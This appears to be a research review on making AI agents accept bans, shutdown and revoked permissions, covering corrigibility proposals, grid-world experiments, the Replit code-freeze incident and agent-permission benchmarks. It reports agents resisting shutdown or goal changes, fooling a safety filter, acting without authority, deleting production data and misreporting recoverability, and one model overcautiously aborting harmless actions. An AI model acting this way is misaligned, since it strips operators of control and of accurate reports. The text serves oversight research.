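An agent that ignores a ban has no reason to resist it, but plans badly while the ban is in force. If the agent instead takes the ban into account, it plans well but may find that the best plan is to get rid of the ban.

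The first agent plans worse when its earlier steps rely on the banned action. The mail agent gets a penalty of 5 instead of 3 because it can't archive a message after marking it. If it could, and the check made it archive a marked message whenever it tried to delete one, its penalty would be 3, the same as for an agent that knew about the ban.

The danger from the second agent depends on how hard the ban is to remove. The agent gains from editing the rule file only if doing so reduces its reward by less than 2, the difference between deleting and archiving. An operator could therefore protect the file well enough that editing it would reduce the reward by more than that, and the agent would archive. But, as with substitute actions, this works only if the operator finds every route around the ban. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a program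 learned to filter out an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

Three later proposals try to combine good planning with a willingness to accept control.

### Planning in an altered model of the world

With counterfactual planning, the agent learns a model of the real world, and the designer specifies how a second model, the planning world, should differ from it. The agent works out which action would be best in the planning world and performs that action in the real world. A designer can use this to build an agent that has no direct incentive to protect itself from its stop button, because the button has a different effect in the planning world.

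For the mail agent, the designer could leave the ban out of the planning world. The agent would then behave like Q-learning and mark messages it can't delete. The designer could instead keep the ban in the planning world and remove only the agent's influence over it, so that deletion stays blocked whatever the agent does to the rule file. Marking a message then costs 5, archiving it costs 3, and editing the file before archiving costs 4. The agent archives, which is the best plan under the ban and the one the operator wants. To re-enable deletion, the operator changes the planning world so that deletion works.

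This method requires the designer to find the ban in the learned model and separate it from everything else, which may be difficult in a large neural network. The method also removes only direct incentives. Indirect ones may remain, for example if the agent can get another program to delete messages for it and the planning world doesn't rule this out.

### Ranking deference above the task

The second proposal changes the agent's goals instead of its model of the world. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals. "Corrigible" means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, the goals are to defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent maximises

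$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5,$$

where the weights get smaller from left to right. If the value of the task always lies between $-B$ and $B$, one of the conditions on the weights is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

Suppose $B = 1$ and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. In the basic one-round version, the agent can act at once and disable the off switch, wait for a human's decision, or shut itself down. Waiting gives $U_1 = 1$ and the other two options give $U_1 = -1$, so not waiting loses 20 points. Lying less, having less impact and doing the task better can recover at most $12 + 5 + 2 = 19$ points, so the agent waits however valuable the task is.

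Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make agents corrigible in every environment of a certain class, including ones where the agent can rewrite its own rewards. The weighted sum above is still a single number, but the one-round game has no action for rewriting rewards, so the positive result depends on the simpler setting as well as on the five goals.

In practice, an agent would have to learn the five goals from data. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure in one round is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. To prove that people also benefit on average, he assumes that the human shuts the agent down whenever continuing would be worse, and that shutting it down at the start would do no harm on average. An operator who approves requests without reading them would violate the first assumption.

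The framework is also too coarse for an operator who wants to disable a single action type. In the version with several rounds, the agent can ask for approval of a particular action, but the human can only approve it or shut the agent down for good. The human cannot, for example, refuse a deletion, let the agent archive instead, and allow deletion again the next week. A designer would have to add such an option and check that the proofs still hold.

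### Goals that accept updates

The third proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies an existing goal so that the agent has no reason to avoid changes to it. An operator could then ban deletions by changing the goal to penalize them heavily.

The construction first lets the agent refuse any change to its goal at no cost. Each action $a$ then has two versions: $a_0$ refuses changes and $a_1$ accepts them. If $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal $G$ when it takes $a$ and refuses, the new reward is

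$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [i = 1].$$

The last term is a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Long-term consequences still matter because $Q_G$ includes them.

Before the operator bans deletion, the mail agent expects a cost of 1 for marking and deleting a message. If it could interfere with the ban in advance at a cost of 1, the total would be 2. Interfering gains it nothing, because its estimate is already calculated as if it could refuse the ban at no cost. So it marks the message and accepts the ban to get the bonus. Once its goal has changed, it archives the remaining messages. The agent thus ignores bans that may come later but takes the current one into account. As a result, it may already have marked messages that it can no longer archive. To re-enable deletion,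 the operator changes the goal back, and the agent accepts that change for the same reason.

This argument requires that the agent can refuse a change without penalty but is penalized for blocking it in any other way. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself, and the environment must respond in the same way whatever the agent's goal is, except for the chance that a change of goal fails. The proof covers changes to the goal, so the agent may still have a reason to remove an outside check that the operator adds without changing the goal. Because the agent can refuse changes, a failure in training would leave it with an easy way to do so.

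Two experiments compared the method with other training schemes in small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal crosses a tile that shuts it down 90% of the time. The agent can avoid this by refusing the shutdown or by pressing a button that disables the tile. When this was the only active shutdown tile, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, and agents with any of the other schemes did so in less than 10%. One of these other schemes made refusing impossible, which led its agents to press the button instead in 80% of runs.

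In the second experiment, agents picked fruit and could receive a change of goal that required them to leave unripe fruit alone. Agents with ordinary training refused the change about 95% of the time, while agents with the transformed goal accepted it 95 to 98% of the time. A large reward for accepting worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents with this reward also tended to pass up ripe fruit to look for the fruit that would trigger the change. Similarly, an operator who rewards an agent too much for accepting a ban may give it a reason to provoke one.

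## Language-model agents that lose a permission during a task

The learning agents above need many trials to learn a new constraint, whereas a language-model agent can receive one in a single sentence halfway through a task. Several experiments from 2026 tested how language-model agents respond when this happens.

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a host, the program that runs the model. The model only produces text, so to act, it writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a delete tool and the number of the message to delete. The host carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again.

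An operator can try to ban deletion by writing "don't delete messages" into the model's instructions, but the delete tool still works, so the ban fails if the model requests a deletion. The instruction works like a belief about what the agent may do, whereas a rule in the host blocks every deletion request, whatever the model has read or written.

The operator can lift the host's ban by removing the rule. If the ban is an instruction to the model, the operator usually adds a later message that allows deletion again. Both messages then remain in the text, and the model has to give priority to the later one.

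Instead of applying fixed rules, a host can refer a request to the user, a second model or a developer's function. *Choose a permission mode* describes the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Manual mode, the host asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic explains that developers who build on the same software can also supply their own function, which the host calls when no earlier step has settled a request. A second model can misjudge an action, but the model that requested the action still doesn't make the decision.

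### A code freeze written as an instruction

In July 2025, SaaStr.AI founder Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted data from the production database, which holds the live records. According to SFist (2025), it also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before implementing them.

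The freeze and the directive were both instructions to the model. The agent could still run commands on the production database throughout, so nobody had to re-enable that action afterwards.

Lemkin had to restore the data, and the agent told him that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier saved state, would not work. LatestLY reproduces a later post in which he says the rollback worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The data was recoverable in both accounts, so an operator shouldn't rely on an agent's own report of what it can undo.

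A rollback can also remove the constraint. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback covers the whole development environment, including database changes and the conversation with the AI. If a user announces a freeze and then rolls back to a point before the announcement, the announcement may disappear from the model's input, and the user would have to repeat it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several fixes. The company began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a "planning-only" mode. According to Tom's Hardware, he also promised that a code freeze would hold in future. Separating the databases enforces the constraint through access instead of instructions, because an agent with access only to the development database can't delete production data, even if its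 model outputs a command to do so.

### Read-only planning

Some coding agents already have a planning mode. Snowflake, a data software company, describes its version in *Agent mode and Plan mode*. In Agent mode, the default, the agent can use all its tools and can edit files, run commands and change databases. In Plan mode, it can read files, search documentation and ask questions, but it can't modify files or run destructive commands. It produces a plan, which the user reviews and approves before the agent writes any code.

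In Plan mode, the constraint comes from a software setting rather than the user's request. Leaving the mode gives the agent back exactly the tools it had before. This is more reliable than a code freeze only if the host refuses edits in Plan mode. If the mode only added a sentence to the model's instructions, the agent could still edit files.

The agent may regain permission for more actions than the user approved. The user has read one plan, but Agent mode allows every edit and command, including ones that the plan doesn't mention. To limit the agent to the plan, the host would have to check each action against it.

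### Approval withdrawn halfway

Even an approval for one specific action can go out of date before the agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors had since fixed in three agent products. In twelve cases, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. In one of these five, the product carried out a queued action even though the operator had tightened the policy in the meantime.

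To find out how models respond to such changes, Santos-Grueiro gave five of them 18 tasks that each end in a lasting change, such as an update to a support ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which someone had given it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something that it depended on, such as the version of the ticket. There were three conditions:

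- **Silent:** the agent received no signal.
- **Notice:** the result of the agent's preparation step included a factual notice of the change.
- **Status:** the agent received no notice, but could use a tool to check whether the approval still held.

Each task ran under two different changes in each condition, and twice with no change, with and without the status tool. Santos-Grueiro repeated all eight versions with a service that checked the approval again before writing. That makes 16 runs per task and 288 per model. The table shows how often the agents completed the task without valid approval when the service made no such check:

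| Model | Silent | Notice | Status | Runs in which the agent checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

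The silent results make the models look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change and any completion was therefore unauthorised. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record, but the four models with complete data still finished without authority in 8 to 13 of them.

Notices worked well for the three strongest models. After a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 tasks by permitted means and left 24 unfinished without making an unauthorised change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 8 and left 28 unfinished in the same way. Stopping was usually the right response, because only 14 of the 36 permission changes left a permitted way to finish.

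A status tool helped much less because most of the agents seldom used it, so an operator who disables an action should tell the agent rather than expect it to check. The notice can still come too late. In 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions after a notice, Qwen had requested the final change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

Claude Fable 5's provider refused 107 of the model's 288 runs under a cybersecurity policy, so the model's figures cover only the remaining 181. The tasks are synthetic, and each ran once per condition, so small differences between models are unreliable.

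Measures of task success can miss actions that an agent takes after losing permission. Santos-Grueiro also added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. When the approval disappeared just before the first change, four of the five models made the change anyway in all three tasks. They still received full marks, because the benchmark compares only the final database with the expected one.

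Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol received a validation result and had to commit the change or abort, with no chance to check again. It committed only 4 of 215 actions marked as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones.

### After a refusal

In the other half of the main experiment, the service checked the approval and wrote the change in one indivisible step, so it made no unauthorised changes, whatever the model requested. This left open whether the agents could still do their job.

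For each model, 108 of these runs included a change. In 66, the owner withdrew permission without replacing it, so the agent had to stop. In the other 42, the agent could still finish the task, for example by reading the new version of the ticket and preparing the update again. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the task in 30 of the 42 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 29, Gemma in 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were runs that its provider refused.

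A coding experiment tested substitute actions. Agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production, but the owner withdrew approval for production after the agent had read that approval. The instructions named a fallback, a staging server with its own approval. When the publishing service didn't check for approval, the three strongest models published to production in all 12 runs, with code that passed its tests. When the service did check, they published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one.

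The owner had approved this substitute in advance and told the agent about it, which wasn't true of the mail agent's move to the trash. So the experiment doesn't show what these models would have done if they'd had to find a substitute themselves.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, also found that guidance helps after a refusal. They studied tasks that require a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made the service for that step fail. With no check, some agents continued without the protection. GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with a check that only refused unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when the check also explained which requirements were missing and how to meet them. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, but two other models gained little or nothing.

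Notices appeared less effective in another of their experiments than in Santos-Grueiro's. In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected operations after a verification tool had correctly reported that a protection was missing. The four models included GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, so the difference may come from the models as well as the tasks.

A notice can't help when the model produces no text between a change and the action it affects. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a tool request until a person approves it and then carry it out. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during this pause, so the model had no opportunity to reconsider. In 23 runs, LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. In matching runs with an added check at the moment of execution, the host refused all 28.

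### Fixed and live checks

A host can check every action and still enforce an outdated rule. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of their system, ARGUS. The fixed version used the permissions in force when the session began, while the live version fetched the current permissions from the host each time the agent attempted a sensitive operation.

The tests ran both versions on file changes, uploads, database queries and payments. In seven of the 14 test conditions, the authority behind an operation changed after the agent had planned it, for example because someone revoked the permission, it expired, or the policy changed. Each of these seven conditions had four cases in each of the four areas, so each version faced 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. The fixed version rejected none of them, and the live version rejected all of them.

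The zero is expected, since the fixed version could not learn that anything had changed. The more useful result is that the live version let legitimate work resume, both in all 16 cases where the authority was still valid and in all 16 where the data had changed and the system first obtained fresh evidence about it. However, a script carried out the steps after the initial failure, so these cases test the check and not a model's ability to recover.

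In one of the seven conditions, the authorisation service didn't respond, and the live version refused those operations too. This is the safer default, but an outage then disables every action that needs a check.

#### Combining approvals

A live check can also go wrong by combining parts of different approvals. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a ticket that someone approves for an update at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone approves the update for that version but later revokes the approval. The check could wrongly allow the update by combining the live status of the first approval with the version number in the second.

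A check that asks separately whether some approval is live and whether some approval names the current version gets two positive answers. To prevent this, Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to meet every condition. If $J$ ranges over approvals and $i$ over conditions, the correct test is

$$\exists J\ \forall i:\ J \text{ meets condition } i,$$

whereas the faulty one is

$$\forall i\ \exists J:\ J \text{ meets condition } i.$$

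The correct test also handles overlapping permissions. If two people have each approved the same change and one withdraws, the other approval is still enough. An operator who revokes one approval to disable an action may therefore find that another approval still allows it.

#### A short delay

Disabling an action may not take effect at once if one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation that the data service can use once, for one exact change, within a time limit $\tau$. If the owner revokes the approval after that, the reservation still works until it expires. Where each service's clock is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the change can happen up to

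$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the reservation was issued. With a limit of ten seconds, an action can outlive its permission by about ten seconds. A shorter limit narrows this gap, but legitimate changes may then expire before the agent completes them. Immediate revocation would require a way to cancel reservations or coordinate the two services.

### Repairing permissions when instructions change

Users often change only part of a request. If the host then cancels every permission, it has to ask the user about everything again, but if it keeps them all, it may act on outdated ones. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which permissions depend on which facts, so that the host can cancel only the permissions that the change affects.

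Suppose an agent is booking flights for passengers A and B, and the user changes B's travel date. The host marks B's old date as invalid, along with everything that depends on it, such as the flight the agent had chosen for B. Everything about A stays valid. If B's new flight costs more than the user's price limit, the host asks the user only whether to raise the limit for B.

The record is a graph whose nodes contain permissions from the user, facts from trusted sources, and items that the host derives from these. Each node has a version number, and each derived item stores the versions of the nodes it came from. If one of those versions changes, the host can't use the derived item until it has recalculated it. The designer chooses one of three rules for authorising each derived item:

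| Rule | When the host treats the item as authorised | If a source changes and then changes back |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit | The permissions it depends on are in force. | Authorisation returns automatically. |
| Bounded | Those permissions are in force and the item is within a stated limit. | Authorisation returns automatically. |
| Confirm | The user has approved this version of the item. | The user has to approve it again. |

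The last column follows from how the graph updates its versions. Suppose a fare rises from \$80 to \$120 and falls back to \$80, while the user's limit stays at \$100. The host can pay without asking again, because payment falls under the bounded rule. But suppose the user has agreed to lose \$152 by paying a \$348 fare with a \$500 non-refundable certificate. If the fare changes and then returns to \$348, the host has to ask again, even though the loss is the same.

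A designer can thus choose for each action whether it is restored automatically. If the office agent's payments inherited their authorisation from messages, restoring messages would also restore payments, as under the recovery postulate. If payments needed confirmation instead, they would stay off until someone approved them, as with the belief base.

#### Asking for as little as possible

When an action lacks several permissions or facts, the host doesn't need to ask for those that will follow from others. Let $M$ be the set of missing items, and write $m' \prec m$ if $m$ follows from $m'$ through inherit rules alone. The host asks only for

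$$F = \{m \in M : \text{there is no } m' \in M \text{ with } m' \prec m\}.$$

If $d_1$ inherits from $p$, $d_2$ inherits from $d_1$, and $q$ is a separate approval, then the host asks for $p$ and $q$. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the smallest set that covers everything missing. Asking for the smallest set doesn't guarantee the shortest conversation, because an answer can reveal a new problem. If the action would break a business rule that the user can't change, the host blocks the action without asking.

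Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, with another model playing the user. Without a guard, 75 of the 492 runs included at least one unsafe change, compared with 8 with the graph. On the airline tasks, they also tried a version that cancelled all permissions after each change and asked for everything missing. With this version, the models safely completed 60 to 70% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 64 to 80% with the full method.

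A second test changed permissions or facts just before an action and limited how many questions the host could ask. When the host could ask up to four questions, the graph led to a safe and successful outcome in 91.7% of cases. Cancelling all permissions after every change was never unsafe, but it succeeded in only 37.5% of cases because the host ran out of questions. Reusing old approvals without checking them succeeded safely in 25%. Fixed rules supplied the answers, so the test doesn't show how real users would respond.

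The method relies on a developer to list the dependencies correctly. If the developer forgets that B's flight depends on B's date, the host will keep the old flight authorised after the date changes.

### Measuring runtime controllability

The experiments so far measure whether an agent acts without permission. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue for a broader requirement they call controllability. A system is controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it still does its ordinary work without them. They argue that training a model to behave well isn't enough, because good behaviour on average doesn't guarantee that a person can stop the agent in a particular case.

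ControlBench tests whether agents obey controls such as restrictions and stop signals. It has 900 tasks in six high-risk categories, each with an objective, a control condition, a behaviour that the condition rules out, and a criterion for judging the result. The agent fails if it completes the forbidden behaviour or makes material progress toward it.

Without safeguards, OpenClaw, an open-source agent running GPT-5.2, failed on 63% of the tasks. It failed on 58% with a set of publicly available safety skills (packages of instructions and scripts) and on 59% with a system that selects skills automatically. It failed most often on tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, at 93% without safeguards and at least 90% with either safeguard.

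Neither safeguard is a binding check like those in the studies by Santos-Grueiro and by Ma and colleagues. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantees that a stop signal will halt the agent or that a restriction will stay in force for the whole task. The small improvement is therefore evidence against relying on added skills, but it provides little evidence about what a host that refuses actions could achieve.

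The main results also come from a single model, which newer ones have since replaced. A more basic problem is that the tasks test two abilities at once, recognising harm and yielding to a restriction. Li and colleagues generated candidate tasks with adversarial prompting methods, and many of the objectives are harmful in themselves, so an agent that goes ahead may have failed to recognise the harm, failed to yield, or both. An agent that refuses a task because it is harmful passes, even if it would ignore an operator who told it to stop doing something harmless.

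Running the same tasks without the control condition would help separate the two. If the failure rate stayed the same, the condition would have no effect on it. A more direct test would use harmless tasks with a restriction. Santos-Grueiro's ticket updates come close to this, because the only thing wrong with the action is that the agent no longer has permission.

ControlBench also doesn't measure whether an agent resumes an action once the operator allows it again, which operators need from a revisable constraint. Its failure rate counts only forbidden behaviour, so an agent that stopped and never resumed the action would get a perfect score.
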